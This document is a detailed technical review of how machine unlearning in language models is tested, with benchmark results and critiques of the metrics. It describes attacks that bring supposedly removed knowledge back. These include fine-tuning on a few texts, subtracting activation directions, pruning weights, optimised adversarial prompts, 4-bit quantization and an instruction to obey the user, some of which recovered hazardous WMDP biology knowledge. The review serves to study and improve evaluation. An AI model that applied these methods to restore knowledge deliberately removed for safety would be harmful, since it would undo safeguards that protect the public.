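To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled ten replies without seeing its scores, and the labels agreed with the judge on seven. A reply from the SimNPO model listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but the stored answer was a florist and a game developer. This reply scored 0.739, probably because the rest of the sentence matched. A reply from the AltPO model scored only 0.412, although it repeated a stored sentence about another author's themes word for word. A reply that correctly disclosed an author's identity scored 0.190, so it counted as no leak.

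The judge flagged two of the four replies that the researcher considered harmless, and missed one of the six that leaked. If it flagged half of all harmless replies, a model that revealed nothing would still have an attack success rate of 50%. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies for variety and say the audit cannot estimate the judge's accuracy. A usable estimate would need a few hundred randomly chosen replies, including some from a retrained model.

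A moderately accurate judge can distort a low leak rate. Suppose it catches 90% of real leaks but also flags 30% of harmless replies. If 20% of replies really leak, it will report a leak rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, about double the true rate.

Retries increase the chance that a judge's error is counted as a leak. If the judge flags 20% of harmless replies, five attempts at a question the model cannot answer would produce an apparent success 67% of the time. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many attempts each question received. Evaluations need to state this number and give any comparison model the same number of attempts.

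### Guessable and unguessable answers

The study's main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A retrained model could easily guess this from the name. A reply stating that Al-Kuwaiti is male also counts as a leak.

Other replies are much stronger evidence. The NPO model reproduced a 27-word sentence about how the professions of Nikolai Abilov's parents had influenced his writing. A model that had never seen the sentence would have about a 1 in 134 million chance of producing it, even with a 50% chance of guessing each successive word. The model that wrote the attacks is very unlikely to have supplied the wording, because it had not been fine-tuned on TOFU.

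The table shows roughly how the floor depends on what leaks, assuming independent guesses. The figure for occupation assumes 200 equally likely ones.

| Information | Chance of guessing it once | Chance within 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A random ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| A 27-word sentence, at 50% per word | 1 in 134 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| An occupation | 0.5% | 39% |
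| A person's gender | 50% | Almost 100% |

For a long, unique text, any realistic floor is close to zero, so one exact reproduction is convincing evidence that the text influenced the model, provided that the text does not also appear in the retain set or the prompt. A famous passage from a newspaper article might fail this condition because other websites quote it. A correct answer about a person's birthplace, occupation or gender means little until the evaluator knows how often a model without the data gives the same answer.

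The study thus gives strong evidence that NPO and AltPO left some training text in place, but much weaker evidence about how much. If guessable questions accounted for most of the successes, the same questions should have produced high scores for every method. But scores for the same question and attack style were only weakly correlated between methods (−0.02 to 0.29). This suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation, although a noisy judge would also weaken the correlations.

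An evaluator could largely separate leaks from guesses by attacking a retrained model with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts. On TOFU this requires one more round of attacks, since the retrained model already exists. The evaluator could then report the difference between the two models for each question, or leave out the questions that the retrained model answers correctly. A developer without a retrained model could use an earlier checkpoint, or ask people who have never seen the data to guess the answers.

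### Beyond the training wording

Many extraction tests reuse the questions or sentences the model was trained on. A method can suppress the model's responses to those prompts while other questions can still extract the same facts. Shah and colleagues found this with questions that require several steps. Wang, Jing and colleagues, in *Erasing Without Remembering*, evaluated 15 methods on three datasets and found that unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers.

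Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an auditing framework that covers TOFU, RWKU and the Harry Potter model in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* For TOFU and Harry Potter, they had GPT-4o write new questions with short answers. A model gets less credit for repeating the question's words when the answer is short, which reduces the problem that misled the Microsoft study's judge. The researchers then tried five kinds of prompt-based attack, alone and in combination, and scored the replies by ROUGE.

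Their clearest result comes from refusal training on 30 people, which lowered an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on questions about ten of them, all famous, from 0.794 to 0.456. When they added a general instruction to obey the user, the score returned to 0.805. The instruction contained no facts about anyone, so the knowledge must have come from the model. On TOFU, by contrast, a model's score fell from 0.732 to 0.212 after it learned to refuse questions about ten authors, and the most effective combination of attacks raised it only to 0.317.

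Other results show how unreliable the score can be. All twelve unlearned versions of Phi-3, a smaller model, scored higher on RWKU than the original, at 0.70 to 0.77 compared with 0.63. Unlearning is unlikely to have increased their knowledge of these people. ROUGE recall does not penalise extra words, so longer replies could raise the score.

The choice of questions may also have affected the scores. For the Harry Potter test, Chen and colleagues discarded questions that the original and unlearned models both got right or both got wrong. Most of the 35 remaining questions were therefore ones the unlearned model had just got wrong. Its score rose from 0.568 to 0.779 with the instruction to obey, but some of its earlier mistakes may have been chance, and it could have corrected them when asked again in any form. The framework's results also lack a model that never learned the material, so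 they provide no floor.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, examine text that is not in the forget set but that a model could learn to predict from it. Their program generates such text in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model further on the forget set.
2. Generate new sentences and repeatedly rephrase them, so that the model's internal representation of them moves away from that of the forget set.
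3. Keep the fluent sentences whose probability rose clearly during the extra fine-tuning, which suggests that the forget set teaches something about them.

They used NPO and RMU to unlearn a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and WMDP's biology material, each from three models, which gave 18 unlearned models. They then applied seven metrics to the forget set and to 100 of the new sentences, and called a metric inconsistent if its averages on the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation. The metrics were inconsistent in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%). In 68 of those 77, the new sentences appeared less forgotten than the forget set.

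The novel produced 38 inconsistencies in 42 comparisons, about half of the total, compared with 17 for the toxic comments and 22 for WMDP. One of the seven metrics, a variant of ACR, fixes the prompt length and counts how many tokens of the target the model reproduces. By this measure, the new sentences appeared less forgotten in 16 of the 18 models. An extraction test that uses only the forget set's own sentences can therefore give a much more favourable result than one that uses related text.

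Jia and colleagues consider the objection that the unlearning methods, rather than the metrics, may be at fault. They reply that a metric for copyright or safety should still report the worst result across the forget set and related text. That seems right if the developer has promised to remove everything the model learned from a book. It is less clear if the developer has promised to match a retrained model, because nobody measured how a retrained model would score on the new sentences. The program selects sentences that the original model already assigns fairly high probability to, and a retrained model might also assign high probability to many of them.

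An earlier experiment in the same paper has a similar problem. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 12 novels and fan fiction based on them, then made it unlearn one of the novels. According to the metric, the model often had not forgotten the fan fiction based on that novel, especially sentences that it represented very differently from the novel's own. But the fan fiction was in the training data and not in the forget set, so a retrained model would have learned from it too. Fine-tuning a model on everything except that novel would show how much knowledge of the fan fiction should remain.

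## Recovery tests and traces inside the model

Unlike an extraction test, which changes only the prompt, a recovery test changes the unlearned model itself and then checks whether the forgotten knowledge returns. For example, the evaluator might train the model a little further or store its weights less precisely. Such changes also happen in ordinary use, because people fine-tune published weights for their own purposes and compress them to run on cheaper hardware. If knowledge returns, the evaluator has to work out whether it was still in the weights or the model learned it during the test.

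### Relearning from a few examples

Relearning is strong evidence of incomplete removal when the extra training could have taught the model very little. Suppose an unlearned model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, and 62 after training on ten texts that contain none of the answers. The most likely explanation for the 32 additional correct answers is that the model still held those facts and the training restored its access to them.

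Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* when they tested Zephyr on WMDP's biology questions. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU. Training the unlearned model on five texts from the forget set raised its score to 62.4%. Those texts are about hazardous biology, so they might contain a few of the answers. But training on ten texts from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised the score almost as much, to 61.6%, and accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points.

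They also tried methods that involve no training. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, which used DPO to make the model refuse. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Treatment after unlearning | RMU | NPO | Safety training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Training on five forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Training on ten retain-set texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
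| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The direction is the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous questions. Subtracting it while the RMU model ran restored all of the lost accuracy. This version of the test needs the original model, which could have supplied some of the recovered information. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the direction from the unlearned model alone, RMU's accuracy still rose to 54.6%, recovering about 70% of what was lost.

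WMDP scores should be compared with those of models that never learned the material. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored about 40%. A rise from 30% to 40% could therefore mean only that the model has regained an ordinary ability to reject implausible options. RMU's 62% is far above that baseline, but NPO's 40.4% after the removal of some weights is about the same as the baseline, so it is little evidence about hazardous knowledge.

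Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as safety training does. The RMU results support this well. NPO was harder to reverse, which they take as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. Some of its resistance may come from general damage that a few examples cannot repair. However, training on 1,000 retain-set texts fully restored the biology score for all three methods, including NPO.

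### Whether the test teaches the answers

The argument from relearning assumes that training on unrelated text does not improve answers about the forget set. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues question that assumption. (They also describe the five texts behind the 62.4% as coming from the retain set, which is a mistake.)

One experiment used ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. The model, Phi-1.5, came out before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions still significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that unlearning had failed.

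Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations between TOFU's fictional authors, reasoning that each question concerns a different person. But there are ten questions per author, so the training and held-out questions would concern different people only if the researchers kept each author's questions together when dividing the data. They do not report doing so. If they divided the data randomly, with 500 questions in training, about 92% of the held-out questions would concern an author the model had also trained on. Practice with the question format could also explain part of the gain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learning facts about one author helps a model answer questions about another, but good evidence that scores can rise after fine-tuning without any earlier knowledge.

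The format of the extra training can also make a test miss knowledge that is still there. Feng and colleagues retrained two models, one unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on research papers, using retain-set material in both formats. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An outside evaluator who does not know which format the developer used might choose the wrong one, see little recovery and wrongly pass the model. The results also depended on how answers were scored, since fine-tuning restored accuracy measured by letter probability but not by answer-text probability, particularly for NPO.

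*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a related result for gradient ascent, NPO and a third method. Training on text that resembled the forget set in structure restored more of the forgotten knowledge than training on text that shared its topic. Training a small set of added parameters also restored the knowledge faster than training the whole model. Both results are easier to explain if unlearning suppresses answers to certain kinds of prompt, and training on similar prompts undoes the suppression, than if the extra text supplies the missing facts.

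### How much an optimised prompt can carry

A prompt can also supply information to a model, and Feng and colleagues estimate how much. Łucki and colleagues' optimised prompt was about 100 tokens long. Each token is one of roughly 32,000, so it can carry about 15 bits, and the whole prompt could carry about 1,500. WMDP's biology test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying the right option takes 2 bits per question. Doing so for 55% of the questions, roughly the accuracy the prompt achieved, takes 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. On this estimate, the prompt is just long enough to contain those answers.

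It has more room than it needs. Guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right, and a message that only has to raise overall accuracy to 55% can leave some questions to chance. In information-theoretic terms, the message needs at least about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in total.

The prompt has room for the answers, but the search that produced it used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and was not given the answers to the other 1,267. Some information from the original model could still have entered the prompt, because the search favoured prompts that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's. Even so, a string fitted to six questions is unlikely to encode hundreds of separate facts. It could more plausibly restore general access to knowledge still in the model, or lead it to use a shortcut that works across the test, such as choosing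 the longest option.

Feng and colleagues support their objection with an experiment on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a copy of the model on the WMDP biology test until it had largely memorised the test. They then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that copy. Putting this prompt before every question raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set.

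The rise has several possible explanations. The prompt may have carried answers, drawn out biology that the ordinary model knows but does not show when asked plainly, or taught the model to exploit weak answer options. Optimising a second prompt on the ordinary model, without the overfitted copy, would help to separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, an optimised prompt can add 14 points to a model that has not undergone unlearning. Łucki and colleagues' prompt added 24 points to the RMU model. They do not report its effect on the original Zephyr model, so it is unclear how much of the gain was related to unlearning.

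Feng and colleagues draw two principles from their results. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They recommend setting a fixed budget for added information and reporting leaks for several answer formats side by side. They measure added information by counting the bits available to the attacker and by checking how much the same training helps a model that has never seen the data. The second measure seems more useful, because the bit count is only an upper bound on the information the test could have added.

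### A control that never saw the data

The best remedy is to give a retrained model exactly the same treatment. Suppose relearning raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 60%. If the same training raises a retrained model's score from 40% to 44%, the unlearned model ends up 16 points ahead, and the natural explanation is that some knowledge survived unlearning. If the retrained model's score rises from 40% to 58% instead, the gap is only 2 points, which is little evidence of surviving knowledge.

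An experiment with image classifiers shows how misleading a test without this control can be. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied relearning attacks to models retrained without one of ten classes. Before the attack, these models recognised none of the images from the missing class. After the stronger of two attacks, they recognised between 12% and 54%, depending on the class, with an average of about 33%. The models had never trained on those images, so the improvement can't come from surviving knowledge of the class. The features a network learns from nine classes may already provide much of what it needs to recognise a tenth.

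Reporting only the size of the gain can also hide how much knowledge a model ends up with. Suppose relearning takes one model from 25% to 45% and another from 40% to 50%. The second gained half as much but ended up with more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on held-out questions after relearning. To compare two methods, it uses versions of the models that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

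Without a retrained model, an evaluator can use one of the stand-ins described earlier, such as an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model trained on filtered data. The evaluator can also choose training text that lacks the information needed to answer the test questions. Hu and colleagues include such text in BLUR, at three levels of relevance to the forget set. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the character, the next level covers wizards and magic in general, and the lowest is Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. If training on filler text brings back the name of a minor character, the name must have come from the model.

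The evaluator can also divide the forgotten facts into two unrelated groups, train on one and test on the other. According to Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that RMU and two other methods failed such a test, because relearning some facts brought back others not directly related. Practice with the format could also raise the score, so the evaluator could add questions that the original model got wrong. If accuracy on those rises as much as accuracy on the forgotten facts, the training has improved test-taking rather than restored knowledge.

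Some newer methods resist relearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that JensUn++ removed four topics one after another without the earlier ones resurfacing, in three models of three to nine billion parameters. This is useful evidence about accidental recovery, since users often fine-tune models on harmless data, but it does not show that the model matches a retrained one. A retrained model can learn the material normally, and in *DETER*, it was harder to teach a subject to models trained to suppress it than to models that had never seen it. Strong resistance helps when the developer wants to prevent misuse, but for a deletion request it can be another sign of over-unlearning.

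### Compression to fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, an original weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning changed that weight to 0.34, the new value also rounds to 0.3, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, there are 256 values in steps of about 0.006, so the two weights stay distinct.

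*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models compressed to 4 bits tended to recover knowledge of the forget set, while those compressed to 8 bits behaved much like uncompressed ones.

Recovery through quantization largely avoids the objection that the test itself teaches the model the answers. Plain rounding uses no text, so any specific fact that returns must have been in the weights. Some quantization methods do use sample text to choose the permitted values, and evaluators should check that this text is unrelated to the forget set. Recovery through rounding also suggests that the unlearning method left most weights very close to their original values.

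Compression also harms the model, so scores from before and after compression are not directly comparable. On MUSE's news articles, compressing the original model to 4 bits lowered its score for verbatim memorisation from 58.4 to 34.2, its score for knowledge from 63.9 to 54.4 and its utility from 55.2 to 48.2. If a compressed unlearned model scored 30 for verbatim memorisation, that would be about half of the original's uncompressed score but nearly 90% of its compressed score. The evaluator should therefore compress the original and retrained models too, and compare all three at the same precision.

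If compressing the model doesn't bring the knowledge back, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. A method that changes the weights by more than the rounding step will pass this test, even if training on a few examples would restore the knowledge.

### Decoding and transplanting activations

An evaluator with access to the weights can also look for knowledge in a model's intermediate activations. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities. The logit lens, which needs no second model, applies that conversion to earlier layers to see whether the answer is already present there.

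Łucki and colleagues used it on WMDP. With the original model, the best layer gave the right answer 66.2% of the time. With the RMU model, no layer did better than 31.8%, yet training on a few texts restored the same model's score to 62%. The weights can therefore hold knowledge that never appears in the activations. RMU adds noise to the activations when the model detects a hazardous subject, which probably stops the later layers from retrieving the knowledge they store.

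*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), a test that transplants activations from one model into another. The fact to check might be, for example, that Ilse Varga's father kept bees.

1. Give the original model the question and the true answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to "bees".
2. Do this again, but at one layer replace the activations used to predict "bees" with the retrained model's. Record how far the log-probability falls, and repeat for every layer. A large fall means that the original model holds something at that layer which the retrained model lacks.
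3. Ignore layers where the fall is 0.05 or less. For the rest, repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations.
4. Divide the second fall by the first to get the share erased at each layer, limited to between 0 and 1. Average these shares, giving more weight to layers where the first fall was larger.

| Layer | Fall with retrained model's activations | Fall with unlearned model's activations | Share erased |
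|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Ignored |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The score in this example is (0.50 × 0.20 + 1.50 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 + 1.50) = 0.5, so about half of the knowledge is gone. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model has as little of it as the retrained one. To check the score, Lee, Kim and Jo applied it to one-billion-parameter models trained on only part of TOFU's forget set. A model trained without a tenth of the set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50.

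UDS can detect knowledge that the logit lens misses. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a refusal-trained model that was supposed to have forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. The share erased was 0.80 by a logit-lens version of the score, but 0.21 by UDS. Their explanation is that unlearning can shift or rotate the activations, so that the logit lens's fixed conversion step no longer decodes them correctly, while the original model's remaining layers still can.

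Unlearning can also be uneven across question types. In another model, trained to reply "I don't know", UDS averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type, including names and titles. "I don't know" may count as a partial denial of "yes" but not of a book title, so the training probably changed little beyond the final output.

Calculating UDS requires both the original and the retrained model. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest a version for developers who have no retrained model. It skips the second step and averages, over all layers, the falls caused by the unlearned model's activations. It ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). A developer could use it to choose the better of two methods, but not to tell whether either has removed enough, because it has no fixed value that corresponds to a retrained model.

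A low UDS shows that the unlearned model still contains information about the fact in a form the original model can use. The unlearned model's own later layers may be unable to use it, in which case the model would not give the answer when asked. The score is therefore a warning rather than a failure if the developer promised only non-disclosure, but it is direct evidence against a claim that the model matches a retrained one.

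A high score is more ambiguous, because activations full of noise would also make the original model's prediction collapse. Each share is capped at 1, so over-unlearning looks the same as success. All of the tests used TOFU, where each answer is a short phrase that the researchers could pick out automatically.

### Detecting which texts were unlearned

Some internal tests look for a sign that a text belonged to the forget set, without looking for any particular fact. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train two simple classifiers to tell forget-set texts from others. One sees the original model's activations and the other sees the unlearned model's, and the training pushes them to make the same predictions. What the two can both tell about membership is called residual knowledge:

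residual knowledge = H(Y) − average loss of the two classifiers

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a text is in the forget set before anyone looks at the activations. If half the texts are in the forget set, H(Y) is 1 bit, and subtracting an average loss of 0.59 bits leaves 0.41 bits of residual knowledge. Information that only the original model's activations provide counts as unlearned.

In a test of five unlearning methods on TOFU with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, all five had a forget quality between 0.55 and 0.73, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but their residual knowledge differed widely.

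| Model | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The audit needs the original model and a labelled set of texts, but not a retrained model. Goel and colleagues included one only to check that it scored close to zero.

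A classifier that can detect that a question concerns a forgotten author may not be able to recover facts such as the occupation of the author's father. The two classifiers also only have to agree in their predictions, so they may rely on quite different features. The one that reads the unlearned model could be detecting an abnormality that unlearning created, like the traces that FUMA detects. The audit would count this as residual knowledge even if the model had lost every fact about the author.

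The measure correlates moderately with the success of fine-tuning attacks at recovering knowledge. Across models of up to seven billion parameters, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference score. RMU left the smallest trace of the five methods on TOFU, but on WMDP it was the easiest to reverse in Łucki and colleagues' experiments. The models and data differ, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but a developer could not safely infer from a small trace that the knowledge is gone.

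*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) looks for traces without access to activations or weights. The test creates 15 variants of a text by replacing some words with similar ones, and measures the model's loss on each. The losses tended to be similar across variants of texts the model had unlearned, and varied more for texts in the retain set and texts the model had never seen. A small classifier uses 14 summary figures, such as the average and spread of the losses, to sort texts into retained, unlearned and never seen.

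REMIND needs neither the original nor a retrained model, but its classifier must be trained on up to 1,000 texts whose status is known. A developer has such texts, whereas an outside auditor would have to trust the developer's labels.

Averaged over the models tested, REMIND separated the three groups with an AUC of about 0.83, or 0.75 when the texts were reworded. The best of the seven other methods reached 0.62. REMIND's results varied widely. For separating unlearned texts from the rest, its AUC was about 0.94 for RMU on WMDP, but only 0.54 to 0.58 on the TOFU set with ten authors to forget and 0.57 to 0.59 on MUSE's books.

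The comparison texts may explain some of this gap. WMDP has no set of unseen documents, so Cohen and colleagues used its exam questions instead. A classifier could tell these from research papers by style alone, whatever the model had learned. In TOFU, all the texts are questions and answers in the same style. The test did little better than chance when the model had to forget ten authors, but its AUC was 0.75 to 0.79 with twenty, so differences in style cannot explain all of its success.

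Cohen and colleagues describe the flat pattern as residual memorisation, but it is stronger evidence that the text was unlearned than that the model retains its content. A retrained model would treat the text like any other it had never seen. A reliably flat pattern is therefore evidence against a claim that the unlearned model matches a retrained one, but it does not show that anyone could extract the information.

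### Closeness to the original model

Another approach, which requires both the original model and a retrained one, is to test which of the two an unlearned model resembles more internally. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) compared image classifiers in this way after they had unlearned 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether images that one model represents as similar are also similar in another.

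Several methods came close to the retrained model in accuracy. But every unlearned model was closer to the original than to the retrained one when measured by CKA, and the methods ranked in a different order. Kim and colleagues found that the methods either badly damaged the internal representation or changed little except the final step that assigns an image to a class.

We should expect some of this closeness even if unlearning worked. An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights and changes them slightly, whereas a retrained model starts from different random weights and may arrange the same knowledge differently inside. The evaluation doesn't compare two retrained models with different random starts. If they are no more alike than the unlearned and retrained models are, the CKA scores show no trace of the forget set. CKA also compares whole representations, which mostly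 concern the 900 classes the model should keep. Lee, Kim and Jo make a similar point about language models, noting that unlearning can change the overall arrangement of the activations without removing any knowledge.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also finds that a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten while still differing internally from a retrained model. Its ideal reference is the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce, which allows for differences due to chance. An evaluator using this reference would need several retrained models to know how much internal difference is normal, so the test is even harder to apply to a large deployed model than a comparison with a single retrained model.

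## How the metrics themselves have been tested

Researchers can test a metric on models whose training data they chose. If they train some models on a set of facts and keep those facts out of the training data for others, they know what result the metric should give. *OpenUnlearning* introduced such a benchmark for unlearning metrics in 2025. Two studies in 2026 repeated the test with changes, and several metrics ranked very differently.

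### Sixty models with a known history

The test used a Llama model with one billion parameters and TOFU's invented authors. The forget set contained 400 questions about 20 of these authors. The researchers fine-tuned one group of models on data that included the facts about these 20 authors and another group on data that left them out, using three versions of the training data for each group.

| Trained with the facts | Trained without the facts |
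|---|---|
| All 200 authors | The 180 retained authors |
| All 200, with the forget-set answers reworded | The 180, plus forget-set questions with wrong answers |
| All 200, with the forget set rewritten as biographies | The 180, plus biographies of random celebrities |

The researchers trained each version at five learning rates and saved it after 5 and 10 passes through the data, which gave 30 models per group. The variety stops a metric from succeeding by detecting a format. For example, the models trained on wrong answers have seen the forgotten authors' names and the style of the questions, but not the facts.

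Faithfulness is the AUC between the two groups, or the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. With thirty models in each group, a faithfulness of 0.92 means the metric ranks about 828 of the 900 pairs correctly. For each metric, the researchers also found the threshold that best separated the groups, and they later counted a model as unlearned by that metric if it scored below the threshold.

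### Robustness to relearning and compression

The second part of the test used about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, because nobody would deploy them. They also excluded models that still had the knowledge according to the metric, since the aim was to find out whether the metric could be trusted when it indicated successful unlearning.

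For the relearning test, they trained the unlearned and retrained models for one pass over the whole forget set. This teaches the facts to any model, so what matters is whether the unlearned model's score rises faster:

relearning robustness = min(rise in retrained model's score ÷ rise in unlearned model's score, 1)

If the retrained model goes from 0.10 to 0.25 and the unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.40, relearning robustness is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5.

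For the compression test, they stored each unlearned model's weights in 4 bits:

compression robustness = min(score before ÷ score after, 1)

A rise from 0.10 to 0.125 gives 0.8. If the score falls, the metric gets the full 1.

The combined robustness is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.62. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and combined robustness, so a metric with this robustness and a faithfulness of 0.9 would score 0.73. The table gives the results for six of the twelve metrics.

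| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Combined robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation (share of answer tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
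| Membership inference using the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength ranked first overall. Truth ratio was the most faithful metric, but models that scored as unlearned on it often recovered quickly when exposed to the data again. Membership inference separated the two groups well, but its scores often rose after compression, and the researchers warn against relying on it alone.

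The harmonic mean is meant to give a low score to a metric that always returns the same number, which is perfectly robust but useless. But such a metric has a faithfulness AUC of 0.5, so if its robustness counts as 1, its overall score is 0.67, slightly higher than that of loss-based membership inference. Rescaling faithfulness as 2 × AUC − 1 would give the constant metric a score of zero. Extraction strength would still come first, but the probability of a paraphrased answer would drop from joint third to the bottom two.

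### UDS and a different robustness formula

Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the test in 2026 with 20 metrics, including their own metric, UDS, which transplants activations from one model into another. They used the same one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU forget set, with 150 unlearned models from eight methods.

They object that the earlier formulas penalise a metric only when its score rises. Compression can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the earlier formula treats that fall as perfect stability. Their formulas penalise changes in both directions:

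compression robustness = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (after + before)

relearning robustness = 1 − |U − R| ÷ (|U| + |R|)

U and R are the changes in the unlearned and retrained models' scores. If compression lowers a ROUGE score from 0.30 to 0.20, the earlier formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.8.

UDS ranked first, with a faithfulness of 0.97, a robustness of 0.93 and an overall score of 0.95. A score based on the logit lens came second at 0.90, and extraction strength third at 0.88. Truth ratio's faithfulness stayed high at 0.95, but its robustness fell to 0.38, and it dropped from third to ninth among the twelve metrics that both studies tested.

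Using a retrained model as its reference doesn't alone explain why UDS did so well. The reference could give UDS an advantage, since some models in the group without the facts were trained in nearly the same way. But Lee, Kim and Jo also tested membership inference scores adjusted by a retrained model's AUC, and the adjustment did not improve faithfulness, which for the loss-based version was 0.89 with the adjustment and 0.90 without. A stronger reason for caution is that UDS's inventors ran the comparison and used a single dataset.

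The new formulas explain only part of the change in the rankings. Loss-based membership inference scored 0.48 for robustness to compression in *OpenUnlearning* and 0.94 in Lee, Kim and Jo's study. If both studies averaged over models, the new formula could have raised 0.48 to at most about 0.65, so the rest of the increase must come from differences in the models or data. This is probably because *OpenUnlearning* tested compression only on models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, whose small weight changes are the easiest for rounding to erase. Lee, Kim and Jo report no such restriction. The earlier finding that compression undermines membership inference may therefore apply mainly to lightly changed models.

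### Images, text and BLEU

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) applied the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The forget set was a tenth of a benchmark of personal profiles. Of the 13 metrics, BLEU, which was designed for machine translation, had the highest overall score. It measures how many of the short word sequences in the model's answer also appear in the reference answer, and penalizes answers that are too short.

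| Metric | Text models, 2025 | Text models, 2026 | Image-and-text model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference using the loss | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| UDS | Not tested | 0.95 | Not tested |
| BLEU | Not tested | Not tested | 0.95 |

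ROUGE, which also measures word overlap, came second on the image-and-text model but was among the worst metrics in the 2026 text study. At least three features of the image-and-text test could have helped it, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that word overlap works better for images.

First, the two studies reworded different parts of the training data. *OpenUnlearning* reworded the forget-set answers, so some models learned the facts in words that a word-overlap metric would partly miss. Chen and colleagues reworded the questions and kept the original answers. In a separate version, they expanded the answers into two or three sentences. More of their models had therefore learned the exact answers that BLEU and ROUGE compare the output with.

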